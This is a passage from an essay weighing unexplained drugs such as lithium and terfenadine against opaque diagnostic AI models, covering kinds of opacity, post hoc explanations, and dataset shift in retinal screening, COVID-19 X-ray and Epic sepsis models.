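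Howick accepts that mechanistic reasoning can sometimes be enough without a trial. He requires researchers to have identified the mechanisms linking the treatment to the outcome, to know how those mechanisms behave when doctors intervene, and to allow for complexity and chance. His example is radiotherapy for a large goitre, a swollen thyroid gland that presses on the windpipe. Doctors already knew that radiotherapy shrinks goitres and is generally safe, and that a smaller obstruction makes breathing easier. A later trial confirmed that radiotherapy made breathing easier. Few treatments meet these conditions. Encainide and flecainide did not, because cardiologists knew how the drugs affected the extra beats but not what else they did to a damaged heart.

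### Intellectual debt

Both sides in this dispute mostly ask whether one treatment works. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain is more concerned about the effects of relying on many unexplained answers at once. Zittrain (2019) argued in *The Hidden Costs of Automated Thinking* that AI could put society in "intellectual debt", his term for what accumulates when people find out what works and leave the explanation for later. He developed the idea in a book chapter, *Intellectual Debt* (2022), which compares AI with drugs such as modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake and whose mechanism is listed as unknown on its package insert.

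Zittrain thinks this kind of debt is often worth taking on, and that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody could explain it. He worries that each new unexplained drug could interact with all the others. Ten drugs make 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more, while twenty make 190 pairs and over a million combinations. Nobody can test them all, so doctors usually discover harmful interactions after the drugs are on sale.

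The hay fever drug terfenadine went on sale in the United States in 1985. A liver enzyme normally breaks down almost all of it before it reaches the general circulation. Ketoconazole, a drug for fungal infections, blocks this enzyme. In people who took both drugs, terfenadine built up in the blood and disturbed the heart's rhythm, and some of them died. Trials of each drug alone could not have revealed this. Once researchers understood the cause, they could predict, without waiting for more deaths, that other drugs that strongly block the enzyme would also be dangerous to take with terfenadine. They also found that the substance the body makes from terfenadine relieves hay fever without this effect on the heart, and manufacturers now sell it as fexofenadine.

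Zittrain expects similar trouble when one AI system's output becomes another's input. His example is two Amazon booksellers whose software set prices automatically. One always charged 99.83% of the other's price, while the other charged 127.059% of the first's. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, until an ordinary used book about flies cost more than $1.7 million. At one round a day, a $50 book would reach that price in about six weeks.

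The example shows that two sensible rules can interact badly, but neither rule was opaque. The biologist Michael Eisen worked them out from a few days' prices. If they had been opaque models, he would have found it much harder to see what was going wrong. This difficulty is why Zittrain's argument applies to diagnostic AI. A hospital might test one model that estimates a patient's risk of infection and another that uses the estimate to recommend treatment. Testing each alone would not show how well they worked together. The hospital could test the combination, but this becomes impractical as the number of models grows. Zittrain proposes keeping a "balance sheet" of where people rely on unexplained answers, and giving academic researchers access to the data and algorithms behind widely used systems.

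### A narrower premise 2

To survive these cases, premise 2 has to say what kind of evidence is enough. Stone's patients mostly recovered, thalidomide's users slept well, and Halsted's patients had few recurrences at the site of surgery. None of this was good evidence that the treatment did more good than harm. A defensible version of the premise would read:

2. Controlled evidence of benefit and harm, from patients like those who will receive the treatment, made this right, and such evidence does not require a known mechanism.

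Lithium has met the standard of controlled evidence since 1970, and aspirin for heart attacks has met it since 1988. Thalidomide also meets it for leprosy and myeloma. Ether needs an exception because its benefit was obvious without a control group.

Even in this version, knowing mechanisms is still useful, because a trial can miss harms to people who were not in it or who react in unusual ways. Doctors who knew that malignant hyperthermia was a disorder of muscle could test relatives before giving them an anaesthetic, and those who knew how the liver breaks down terfenadine could tell which patients should avoid it. In both cases, doctors needed to know how the drug did harm, not how it produced its benefit. They usually learned this only after patients had died.

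## Not knowing a drug's mechanism and not knowing a model's reasons

Premise 3 of the precedent argument is that the evidence for opaque diagnostic models can match the evidence for unexplained drugs in kind and strength. This comparison treats not knowing how a drug works as similar to not knowing how a model reached its output. If the two differ, evidence that makes up for one may not make up for the other.

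Ruth, an imaginary patient, is 62 and takes lithium for bipolar disorder. She has a chest X-ray because of a cough that will not go away. The radiologist reads the X-ray as normal, but a diagnostic model flags it as probable lung cancer. Ruth's doctor cannot explain how lithium prevents her mood episodes, and nobody can explain why the model flagged her X-ray.

### What doctors know in each case

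Doctors know exactly what lithium is. A chemist can check the purity of Ruth's tablets, and a laboratory can measure how much lithium is in her blood. But doctors don't know which of lithium's many effects on nerve cells prevents her episodes. The missing facts are about the human body, and researchers can find them only by experiment.

The model's developers can measure everything inside it. They can print out every weight and, given enough time, repeat by hand every calculation that turned Ruth's X-ray into a score. They would still not know what in the X-ray raised the score, because millions of numbers do not translate into a description such as "a shadow with an irregular edge".

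If researchers worked out that the model reacts to a slight change in the texture of the lung, they would still have to discover why that texture goes with cancer. That is a question about the body, much like the question of how lithium works. But for now they don't know what the model reacts to, and nothing comparable is unknown in Ruth's lithium treatment. Her psychiatrist knows that she is taking lithium because she has bipolar disorder.

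### Types of opacity

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2020) distinguishes three things people can fail to understand about a program: the rules it follows, how its code carries out those rules, and what happened during a particular run.

A program is functionally opaque when people do not know the high-level rules by which it turns inputs into outputs. Ruth's model is opaque in this way because its developers know how they trained it, but not what rule for recognising cancer the training produced.

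A program has run opacity when people do not know how it ran on a particular occasion, including what data it received and how the hardware behaved. Creel's example is a telescope carried by a balloon, where cosmic rays can flip bits in the stored data. No one could find this fault by reading the code. In Ruth's case, the hospital's software might have altered the contrast of her X-ray before passing it to the model. Even someone who understood the model perfectly would miss this without checking the file the model received.

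Run opacity resembles not knowing whether a batch of tablets is contaminated. Hospitals can reduce it by keeping the input file and a record of the software and equipment they used, just as manufacturers keep samples and batch records. Most critics of diagnostic AI are concerned with functional opacity, which is harder to remove.

In *On the opacity of deep neural networks*, Søgaard divides functional opacity further. A network has training opacity when experts who inspect it cannot say how its weights resulted from its training data. For example, developers might train the same network twice, showing it the same X-rays in a different order each time. One version might flag Ruth and the other clear her, and nobody could say which training X-rays made the difference. A network has inference opacity when experts cannot say why, in general, it gives a particular output for a particular input,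 as when the developers cannot say what in Ruth's X-ray led to the flag.

Training opacity mainly affects developers, who want to know which examples to add or remove. Ruth's doctor has to decide what to do about the flag, and inference opacity affects that decision.

### How many drugs lack a known target

Most approved drugs, unlike precedents such as lithium, have a known target, meaning the molecule in the body on which a drug acts to produce its benefit. *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes* (Gregori-Puigjané, Setola and colleagues, 2012) cites earlier estimates that 7% of approved drugs had no known primary target and that up to 18% lacked a well-defined mechanism. The researchers set out to find the missing targets and discovered that others had already published most of them.

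They began with 1,382 approved drugs in a public database, 127 of which had no listed target. They set aside 49 of these, including diagnostic agents, drugs applied to the skin and unusually large molecules. For each of the remaining 78, a program compared the drug's chemical structure with those of compounds known to bind to more than 2,500 possible targets. A drug that resembled one target's compounds much more closely than chance would predict probably bound to that target too. They then searched the literature for evidence. After this search and an update to the database, only 13 FDA-approved drugs, about 1%, had no plausible target. In a separate list of 1,431 drugs approved around the world, the number fell from 352 to 44.

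They also tested some predictions in the laboratory and found plausible targets for seven drugs that still had none. One was benzquinamide, which prevents nausea. Pharmacologists had believed it acted on histamine and muscarinic receptors, but it had almost no effect on either.

A drug with a known target can still have an unknown mechanism, so the 1% figure understates how much remains unexplained. Lithium and propofol both act on known molecules, but nobody can fully explain how either produces its effect.

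There seems to have been no comparable count since 2012. Later work has cast doubt on some recorded targets. *An isothermal shift assay for proteome scale drug-target identification* (2020) cites evidence that seven cancer drugs then in clinical trials worked even without their presumed targets. Metformin's action was still unclear in 2021, according to *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)*. The result of a new count would also depend on what evidence the researchers accepted. According to *Exploring DrugCentral*, the curators of one large database take targets mainly from drug labels and regulators' reviews, and use the scientific literature for older drugs whose labels do not give a target.

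The precedent argument does not depend on exactly how many drugs lack a known mechanism. If doctors are right to prescribe even one such drug, a missing mechanism is not enough to rule a treatment out. But the 2012 search also shows that pharmacologists tend to learn more about drugs as they study them, so doctors who accept an unexplained drug usually have some prospect of understanding it better.

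### Chan's objection

The philosopher Berman Chan thinks that not knowing a model's reasons is worse for patients than not knowing a drug's mechanism. Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, argues as follows:

- Doctors have a duty to give care that is effective and respects patients' dignity and autonomy.
- To give such care, doctors must be able to explain their diagnoses and treatment recommendations.
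- A doctor who relies on an opaque model cannot explain its diagnosis or recommendation, and the model cannot explain it either.
- Doctors should therefore avoid relying on opaque models, apart from two exceptions.

Chan takes the duty from the American Medical Association's code of ethics, and few people would dispute it. The claim that good care requires explanation is more controversial. He points out that patients may refuse to believe an upsetting diagnosis, and a doctor who can explain it may persuade them to accept treatment in time. Patients who understand a recommendation can also choose better between treatments and may be more willing to tolerate side effects. He cites evidence that patients are more likely to stick to their treatment if their doctors answer all their questions.

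This evidence supports good communication more than it supports explainable models. Ruth's doctor can tell her how often the model is right, what further tests involve and what could happen if she waits. Chan also quotes researchers who found that patients have more faith in a doctor who admits not knowing something and promises to investigate than in one who dismisses the question. Ruth's doctor can promise to find out whether she has cancer, though not why the model flagged her.

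Chan considers lithium the best objection to his view. He replies that a doctor who prescribes it still knows which facts support the choice. Ruth's psychiatrist knows that Ruth's mood is unstable, roughly what kind of people took part in the lithium trials, and how many of them improved. A doctor who follows an opaque model has the output and perhaps a probability, but does not know which facts about the patient influenced it. Even if the developers say the model received Ruth's age, her doctor cannot tell whether it affected the result. Chan accepts that a list of the important factors would not fully explain the result, but he thinks it would be a start.

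This contrast is real but less sharp than Chan suggests. The psychiatrist knows why she chose lithium, but not why it works for some patients and fails for others. Ruth's other doctor also knows why she is taking the flag seriously, which is that the model did well in tests. Both doctors rely on a statistical record, but the psychiatrist can describe the group her record applies to. The lithium trials studied people with bipolar disorder, whom she can identify by talking to them. The model's record covers the people it flags, and nobody can say what their X-rays have in common.

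### Chan's two exceptions

Chan allows a doctor to use an opaque model as a "co-pilot", provided the doctor can confirm its output independently. He compares the model to a spellchecker, which points out a mistake that the writer can then see for herself. If Ruth's radiologist looks again and finds a small nodule behind a rib, she can base the diagnosis on the nodule, and it no longer matters why the model flagged the X-ray.

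If the radiologist still sees nothing, Chan suggests asking a colleague. If she remains unconvinced, she may then follow her own judgement, or tell Ruth about the disagreement, explain that the model is opaque, and let Ruth decide. Chan also suggests that inexperienced doctors might avoid these models, because those doctors are the most likely to defer to them.

Chan's other exception is for patients whose condition is so bad that they have little to lose, usually because ordinary diagnosis or treatment has failed. They must give informed consent, and he would apply conditions like those for experimental drugs.

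Ruth's obvious next step is a CT scan, which shows the lungs in much more detail, but it is not clear how Chan's rule applies to it. Her doctor would be ordering the scan because of an output that nobody can explain, though the scan would provide an independent check. If a further test counts as confirmation, Chan's rule permits opaque models wherever a safe and reliable test is available, and would mainly forbid doctors to treat patients on the model's output alone. If it does not count, the radiologist may disregard the flag and send Ruth home, even though the model may have found a cancer that the radiologist missed.

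### Comparing the patient with the training data

Chan says that he would not prescribe lithium to a patient whose age or ethnicity was very poorly represented in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen reply that a doctor can make the same check on an opaque model by comparing the patient with the people in its training data. If that data included very few women in their sixties, Ruth's doctor would have a reason to give the flag less weight. The doctor can check this without an explanation of the output, provided the developers publish a description of their data.

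This answers the worry about representation but does not tell the radiologist which facts the model relied on. Suppose Ruth had tuberculosis as a child, and the radiologist recognised the scar it left on her lung and dismissed it. If the model was reacting to the scar, its flag gives the radiologist little reason to change her mind, but if it was reacting to something else, the flag is new evidence. Knowing that the training data included many women like Ruth does not tell the radiologist which it was. A human colleague who thought the X-ray looked suspicious could say that he was worried about the scar, and the radiologist could tell him about the tuberculosis.

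A hospital can partly make up for not knowing a model's reasons by counting how often the model is right when it disagrees with the radiologist. In a hypothetical test of 10,000 people, 100 have lung cancer. The model flags 85 of the people with cancer and 600 of those without it, so 12% of the people it flags have the disease. The radiologists find 80 of the cancers and clear 9,520 people, 20 of whom have cancer. Among the people they clear, the model flags 10 with cancer and 490 without, so 2% of the people it flags in that group have the disease.

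Only 2% of the people in Ruth's position therefore have cancer, so a doctor who quoted the overall figure of 12% would alarm her unnecessarily. But 2% is still nearly ten times the rate among all the people the radiologists cleared, which could be a good reason to order a CT scan even if no one can explain the flag.

Such counts become less useful as the doctor takes more facts into account. Perhaps only five of the 500 people in Ruth's position also have an old tuberculosis scar, which is too few to give a reliable rate. Drug trials have the same limitation, but doctors often know enough about a drug to allow for unusual circumstances. If Ruth started a low-salt diet, her psychiatrist would know that her body might retain more lithium, and could check her blood. Ruth's doctor doesn't know enough about the model to allow for the scar in the same way.

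### What patients need to know

When Ruth agreed to take lithium, she needed to know its likely benefits, its possible harms and the alternatives. Her psychiatrist could also honestly tell her that nobody knows how it works, and she could still weigh the benefits against the risks.

Bjerring and Busch argue in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* that a doctor can usually tell a patient more about an unexplained drug than about an opaque model's output. The doctor knows who took part in the drug's trials, how researchers tested it and how large the effect was. An opaque model may combine hundreds of facts about the patient that make no sense together. Bjerring and Busch give the imagined example of a mixture of educational level, distance to work, coffee consumption, hair colour and holidays in Italy.

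Bjerring and Busch's main example is Mary, whose doctor uses a very accurate model to assess her risk of an aggressive breast cancer. The model estimates the risk at 92%, but the doctor cannot tell her why. In a second version, the model ranks treatments for the cancer, with removing both breasts well above the hormonal treatment Mary would prefer. The doctor can describe the side effects of each treatment but cannot explain the ranking. Bjerring and Busch conclude that Mary cannot make a properly informed decision.

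Holm uses this example to defend what he calls the Explanation View, that a clinician is justified in using an opaque model's output in a decision only if an explanation lets her understand why the model produced it. He accepts that validation alone may be enough for some decisions. In his view, the need for explanation comes from shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient deliberate together using the same information. He adds that accuracy cannot settle what a patient should do, because the choice also depends on her values. The treatment with the best chance of success may be wrong for her if it would prevent her from doing what she most enjoys.

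Holm is right about values, but Mary could take hers into account without knowing the model's reasons. She mainly needs to know how much worse her preferred treatment is likely to be and how reliable that estimate is. She could learn both from a trial comparing the two treatments in women with the same ranking.

Mary has a better reason to want an explanation. The model may have ranked hormonal treatment low because many women in its data stopped taking the tablets early. If Mary knew this and was determined to finish the course, she could reasonably discount the ranking. Without the explanation, neither she nor her doctor would know that her determination was relevant.

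How much explanation a patient needs therefore depends on what the doctor is asking her to accept. Ruth can decide whether to have a CT scan based on the 2% figure, the small radiation dose and the chance that a false alarm will lead to a biopsy. She would need more than that if a surgeon proposed to remove part of her lung because of the flag alone. The surgeon could not point to anything on the X-ray, and a second surgeon could not check the reasoning. Ruth could challenge the diagnosis only by asking for another test.

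Blackman and Veerapen compare opaque models with diagnoses of idiopathic disease, where nobody knows the cause, and diagnoses by exclusion, which doctors reach by ruling out the alternatives. Patients routinely agree to treatment in both cases, but their doctors can still describe the symptoms that led to the diagnosis or the alternatives they ruled out. The comparison therefore fits a patient who can't find out what caused her disease better than one who can't find out the reasons for her diagnosis.

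### Explanations after the fact

Some researchers hope to supply a model's missing reasons with a second program that explains its output afterwards. In *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022), Cinà, Röber and colleagues support this work and call the analogy with unexplained drugs "misguided". They point out that medicine requires more understanding for some tools than for others. For example, only specialists may operate X-ray machines, because the machines can fail in ways that someone has to control. The contrast with drugs is weaker than they suggest, since lithium also needs a trained prescriber who knows its dangers. In both cases, the user needs to know when the tool is likely to fail, which is different from having an explanation of each result.

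A common way to explain a model's output is to change the input slightly and see how the output changes. Suppose the model gives Ruth's X-ray a score of 0.80. The explaining program hides one small patch of the image at a time, or several together, and runs the model again. Hiding a patch at the top of the left lung lowers the score to 0.35, while hiding the other patches makes little difference. The program fits a simple formula to these results and highlights the patch at the top of the lung. It uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so the formula describes only how the model behaves on images very similar to Ruth's.

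Holm notes that the radiologist is likely to assume the model reacted to whatever she herself finds important in the highlighted patch. Cinà and colleagues think this problem is worse for images than for medical records, because a blood glucose level means something by itself and a single pixel doesn't. If an explanation showed that a high glucose level had raised a patient's risk score, a doctor could consider whether that made sense.

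Critics have more fundamental objections. Cynthia Rudin argues that these explanations must be wrong, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the same as the model and make the original unnecessary. Boris Babic and his colleagues call them "fool's gold" that gives users a false sense of understanding. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, report several findings that support the critics. In one study, explanation programs produced reassuring explanations for untrained models. In another, users reported about as much trust when given meaningless explanations as when given genuine ones. Other researchers found that explanations made some users more likely to defer to a model uncritically.

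Hatherley and colleagues nevertheless think that explanations can help doctors even if they do not reproduce the model's calculations. One of the colleagues, Bjerring, had earlier written a paper with Busch arguing that opaque models conflict with informed decision-making. The best evidence Hatherley's group offers is a study by Julian Senoner and his colleagues, in which radiologists used a model to help find lung lesions on chest X-rays. Radiologists who also saw heat maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the model's output, and were more likely to follow the model when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. In another study, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change if its input changed.

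These results answer Rudin's argument, because an explanation can be useful even if, as she shows, it cannot be perfect. Holm points out that scientists often learn from simplified models, such as the ideal gas law. But physicists know when that law becomes inaccurate, such as at very high pressure. Few explanation programs have such well-tested limits, and Holm accepts that meeting this standard is the real challenge. The radiologists' improvement also comes from a single study, and Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that in other studies people performed worse with explanations than without them.

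Hatherley and colleagues also argue that critics apply a double standard, because human experts' explanations often do not match how the experts reached their judgements. This is a fair point about how people think. But when a radiologist says she suspects cancer because a nodule has an irregular edge, a colleague can look at the nodule and disagree. Her statement gives him a reason he can check, whether or not it describes how she reached her judgement, while a heat map only shows him where to look. Hatherley and colleagues recognise that explanations alone are not enough, and would combine them with information about a model's reliability and how its developers built it.

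It may be enough for Ruth that the heat map shows the radiologist where to look. If the radiologist finds a nodule in the highlighted patch, she can base the diagnosis on what she sees, even if the heat map was a poor guide to the model's calculations. If she finds only the tuberculosis scar, she has some reason to discount the flag, but only as far as she can trust the heat map. If she sees nothing unusual there, she cannot tell Ruth why the model flagged her, but she can explain that about 2% of people in Ruth's position have cancer, and offer her the CT scan.

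## Dataset shift: whether a tested result holds for new patients

The 2% that Ruth's doctor quotes comes from a test on 10,000 other people. If they had their X-rays on a different machine, or lived where lung cancer is more common, the figure could be wrong for Ruth. Researchers call it dataset shift when the data a model is used on differ from the data its developers built or tested it on.

Grote thinks dataset shift sets models apart from drugs. Doctors often assume that an effect measured in a drug trial will hold in other hospitals if the trial included enough people from every relevant group. Grote argues that they cannot assume this about a model, because its accuracy may fall sharply even in another hospital in the same city. The second hospital may label its data differently, treat different patients or use another camera. Such changes can make any statistical model less accurate,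 but he thinks deep networks are especially vulnerable because they take in so many variables.

If Grote is right, a good trial of a model gives a distant hospital weaker evidence than an equally good trial of a drug. That would undermine premise 3. He admits in a footnote that philosophers dispute how far the results of drug trials carry over, so testing the objection means examining how well results carry over for both drugs and models.

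### Three kinds of shift

Let X stand for what the model receives, such as a retinal photograph, and Y for whether the patient has the disease. P(X) is how common each kind of photograph is, and P(Y) is how common the disease is. P(Y | X) is the probability of disease given a particular photograph, and P(X | Y) describes how photographs look among people who have the disease or among people who don't. Each can change from one hospital to the next:

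- In an input shift, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not. A clinic might begin to see older patients, whose cataracts make their photographs hazy. Each photograph is as good a sign of disease as before, but the model now receives many of a type it rarely met in training.
- In a prevalence shift, P(Y) changes but P(X | Y) does not. A model might move from a specialist clinic to a screening programme, where diseased eyes look the same but fewer people have them.
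- In a relation shift, P(Y | X) changes for some reason other than prevalence. The same input no longer means the same thing.

A model that had learned P(Y | X) perfectly for every possible input would be unaffected by an input shift. Real models only approximate it, and they are least accurate where they had few training examples.

The COVID-19 pandemic caused a relation shift. Samuel Finlayson and his colleagues reported in *The New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021 that in April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model behind the alerts used fever as a warning sign. Once many patients had fevers from the new virus, fever was a much poorer sign of the bacterial infections the model was meant to detect.

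### Prevalence and the value of a positive result

A change in prevalence is the kind of dataset shift whose effect is easiest to calculate. If a model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, about 69% of the people it flags will be ill in a clinic where 20% of patients have the disease. If a screening programme uses the same model on 1,000 people, of whom 2% have the disease, it will flag 18 of the 20 who are ill and 98 of the 980 who are healthy. Only 18 of the 116 flagged people (16%) will have the disease.

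The calculation is quicker with odds. The model flags 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy people, so a flag multiplies the odds of disease by nine. Odds of 1 to 4 (20%) become 9 to 4 (69%), and odds of 1 to 49 (2%) become 9 to 49 (16%).

A hospital can therefore correct for prevalence without understanding the model, if it knows how common the disease is among its own patients. Drug trial results need a similar correction. In ISIS-2, reducing deaths by about a fifth saved 24 lives per 1,000 heart attack patients. The same proportional reduction would save only two per 1,000 among people with a 1% risk of death.

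This arithmetic assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from place to place. They often change, and then a hospital cannot calculate the new figures from the old ones.

### Retinal photographs in Thailand

Grote's main example is a Google model for diabetic retinopathy. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics using the model, and found that its standard for image quality was hard to meet with limited resources. According to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, the model had been about 90% accurate in the laboratory. In the clinics, nurses photographed dozens of patients quickly in poor light, and the model rejected more than a fifth of the images. Staff told the patients whose images were rejected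 to come back. Each image also took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, which limited how many people a clinic could screen in a day.

This was an input shift, but a fairly safe one. The model checked image quality and refused to grade photographs that failed the check, so patients lost time but did not receive false diagnoses. The system accepted almost four-fifths of its images, so Theunissen and Browning (2022) overstate the problem when they say in *Putting explainable AI in context* that it "rarely worked".

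A larger Thai study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), gave a better result. It followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. Retina specialists checked every image as a precaution, and a separate panel of specialists decided the correct diagnoses. For sight-threatening retinopathy, the model's sensitivity was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked the images. Specificity was about 95% for both. The sites also referred patients to a doctor for examination when their images could not be graded.

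The study left out people whose eyes could not be photographed, which slightly favours the model. Even so, the Thai evidence as a whole counts against Grote's use of it. The first clinics had problems with lighting, workflow and slow internet connections, and the later study found no collapse in accuracy on the images the model could read. Google has since said that the model has supported more than 600,000 screenings and is being licensed to partners in India and Thailand, but neither claim measures its accuracy.

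### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays

Models that detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays are a much better example for Grote. Early in the pandemic, several groups reported high accuracy for such models. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt models of this type to find out what the models had learned.

They modelled their first data set on the ones other groups had used. The 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 all came from one American hospital, while the 408 with it came mostly from figures in scientific papers and from websites. Because the two groups came from different sources, a network could score well by learning to recognise the source, without learning anything about the lungs.

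The models did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain. DeGrave and his colleagues used heat maps to look for the reason. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the letters radiographers add to mark left and right. The style of these letters differed between the two sources.

A heat map can mislead, so the researchers tested the clues directly. They swapped the markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The model's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose for the image that received the COVID-19 marker and fell for the other, and they changed more than when the researchers swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top of the image, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 X-rays, also raised the estimate.

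A simpler network lost about as much performance as the larger one, and so did a basic statistical model using features extracted by a network, so the fault was mainly in the data. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* likewise notes that shortcuts are not limited to COVID-19 or to particular network designs, and that adding more data doesn't necessarily remove them.

The model in *Deep Neural Network Augments Performance of Junior Residents in Diagnosing COVID-19 Pneumonia* did less badly. It scored 0.95 on images from its own hospital and 0.86 on images from elsewhere. The score is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen ill patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. All five other methods tested also scored lower on the outside images.

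DeGrave and colleagues also warn that some shortcuts work in more than one hospital, so testing alone may not expose them. If men were more likely than women to have COVID-19 in both hospitals' data, a network that had learned to recognise men's chests would pass a test in the second hospital without having learned to detect the disease. It would later fail in places where most infected patients were women.

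### The Epic sepsis model

The best evidence on how much accuracy varies between hospitals comes from a model that Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released in 2018 to warn staff which patients were likely to develop sepsis. The model was a logistic regression, not a deep network. It gave each of a patient's risk factors a weight and added them up. Doctors could not follow it because Epic kept the details secret.

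Hundreds of hospitals used Epic's sepsis prediction model before outside researchers had published much about its accuracy. In *External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model* (2021), Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. At the threshold they studied, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

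Part of that gap may come from how performance was measured. Epic had defined sepsis differently, and the model's inputs included antibiotic orders, which doctors usually place because they already suspect an infection.

A later study removes the first of these doubts. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) applied one definition of sepsis to 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The original model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The same model was therefore little better than guessing in one place and fairly good in another, as we would expect if Grote's objection is right.

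The study mainly evaluated Epic's second version, released in 2022, which uses a large set of decision trees. Each health system first adjusted the model using its own past records. It did better than the original at every system, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, but the results still varied widely. The table shows each system's results at the threshold that caught 60% of its sepsis cases.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Threshold score (out of 100) | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
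|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 20% |

Prevalence alone cannot explain these figures. Sepsis was more than twice as common at Michigan as at MetroHealth, so a flagged patient at Michigan should have been more likely to have it, but was less likely. If the model had matched its MetroHealth specificity at Michigan, about 39% of the patients it flagged there would have had sepsis, instead of 13%. Wong and colleagues suggest that Michigan's patients were harder to assess. More of them developed sepsis after days in hospital, when they already had other serious problems, while most of MetroHealth's cases began in the emergency department.

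The figures may also overstate the new model's performance. Staff could see its alerts, and the study counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had taken cultures and given antibiotics, which an alert might prompt them to do. Sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals introduced the model, so this effect was probably small. The study also excluded patients who met the criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because the model is unreliable for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

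A model's measured accuracy also depends on whether the evaluation counts patients or individual predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied the second version in 31,951 hospital stays. When they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, the AUC was 0.86. When they counted every score the model produced, it was 0.62, and only 4% of the warnings were right. The second set of figures is more useful to a nurse who has to respond to each alert as it comes.

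By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

### Language models

Large language models depend less on one camera or one hospital's records, because their developers train them on text from many sources. But changes unrelated to the patient's illness can still affect their answers. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Abinitha Gourabathina and her colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology added typing errors, extra spaces or anxious language to patients' messages without changing the medical facts. The four models they tested became about 7 to 9% more likely to advise the patient to manage at home.

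In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Suhana Bedi and her colleagues replaced the right answer in 68 multiple-choice examination questions with "None of the other answers". A model that had reasoned its way to the original answer should still have been able to rule out the other options. All six models did worse, with scores falling by 9 to 38 percentage points.

Newer models have since replaced those in both studies, and the model whose performance fell least in Bedi's study was trained to reason step by step, so current models may be steadier. Neither study compared hospitals, but they show input shifts that a hospital would be unlikely to check for, since few people would expect a patient's spelling to affect medical advice.

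### Drugs that work differently elsewhere

Drug effects also change from one population to another, and doctors have sometimes been slow to notice.

Clopidogrel stops platelets from clumping, and doctors prescribe it after heart attacks, some strokes and operations to open blocked arteries. The drug is inactive until liver enzymes convert it, and one of them, CYP2C19, carries out much of the conversion. Some people inherit a form of the CYP2C19 gene that produces a weak enzyme or none. In 2009 Jessica Mega and her colleagues reported on 1,477 trial patients who took clopidogrel. Among those with at least one faulty copy of the gene, 12.1% had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular causes, compared with 8.0% of the others. The FDA added a prominent warning in 2010. According to the agency, about 2% of white patients and 14% of Chinese patients have two faulty copies, so an average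 from a mostly white trial would overstate the benefit for patients in Shanghai.

Because researchers knew that the conversion step had failed, they could look for a drug that works without it, such as ticagrelor. In the 2021 CHANCE-2 trial, investigators in China gave either ticagrelor or clopidogrel to 6,412 people who carried a faulty copy of the gene and had just had a minor stroke or a brief warning episode. Within the next 90 days, 6.0% of those on ticagrelor had a stroke, compared with 7.6% of those on clopidogrel.

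Carbamazepine, a drug for epilepsy, can cause Stevens–Johnson syndrome, a sometimes fatal reaction in which the skin blisters and peels. The syndrome affects a few in every 10,000 new users in mainly white populations but is about ten times as common in parts of Asia. Doctors suspected an immune reaction, so in 2004 a team in Taiwan examined the genes that help the immune system recognise foreign substances. All 44 of their patients with the syndrome carried a variant called HLA-B*15:02, compared with 3% of the patients who had taken the drug safely.

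Doctors could now test people before prescribing. In a study published in 2011, 23 Taiwanese hospitals tested 4,877 people who were due to start carbamazepine and told the 7.7% with the variant to avoid it. None of the others developed the syndrome, although past rates suggested that about ten would have without testing. But a negative result is much less reassuring for patients in Europe and Japan, where the variant is rare and reactions to carbamazepine are more often linked to a different one, HLA-A*31:01.

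Antibiotics lose their effect over time. At Hammersmith Hospital in London, the bacteriologist Mary Barber found that 14% of *Staphylococcus aureus* infections resisted penicillin in 1946, 38% in 1947 and 59% in 1948. A trial from 1946 would have been badly out of date by 1948. Resistant bacteria make an enzyme that breaks open a ring of atoms in the penicillin molecule. Chemists used this knowledge to make methicillin, whose ring is shielded from the enzyme, but by 1961 British scientists had found bacteria that resisted methicillin in a different way.

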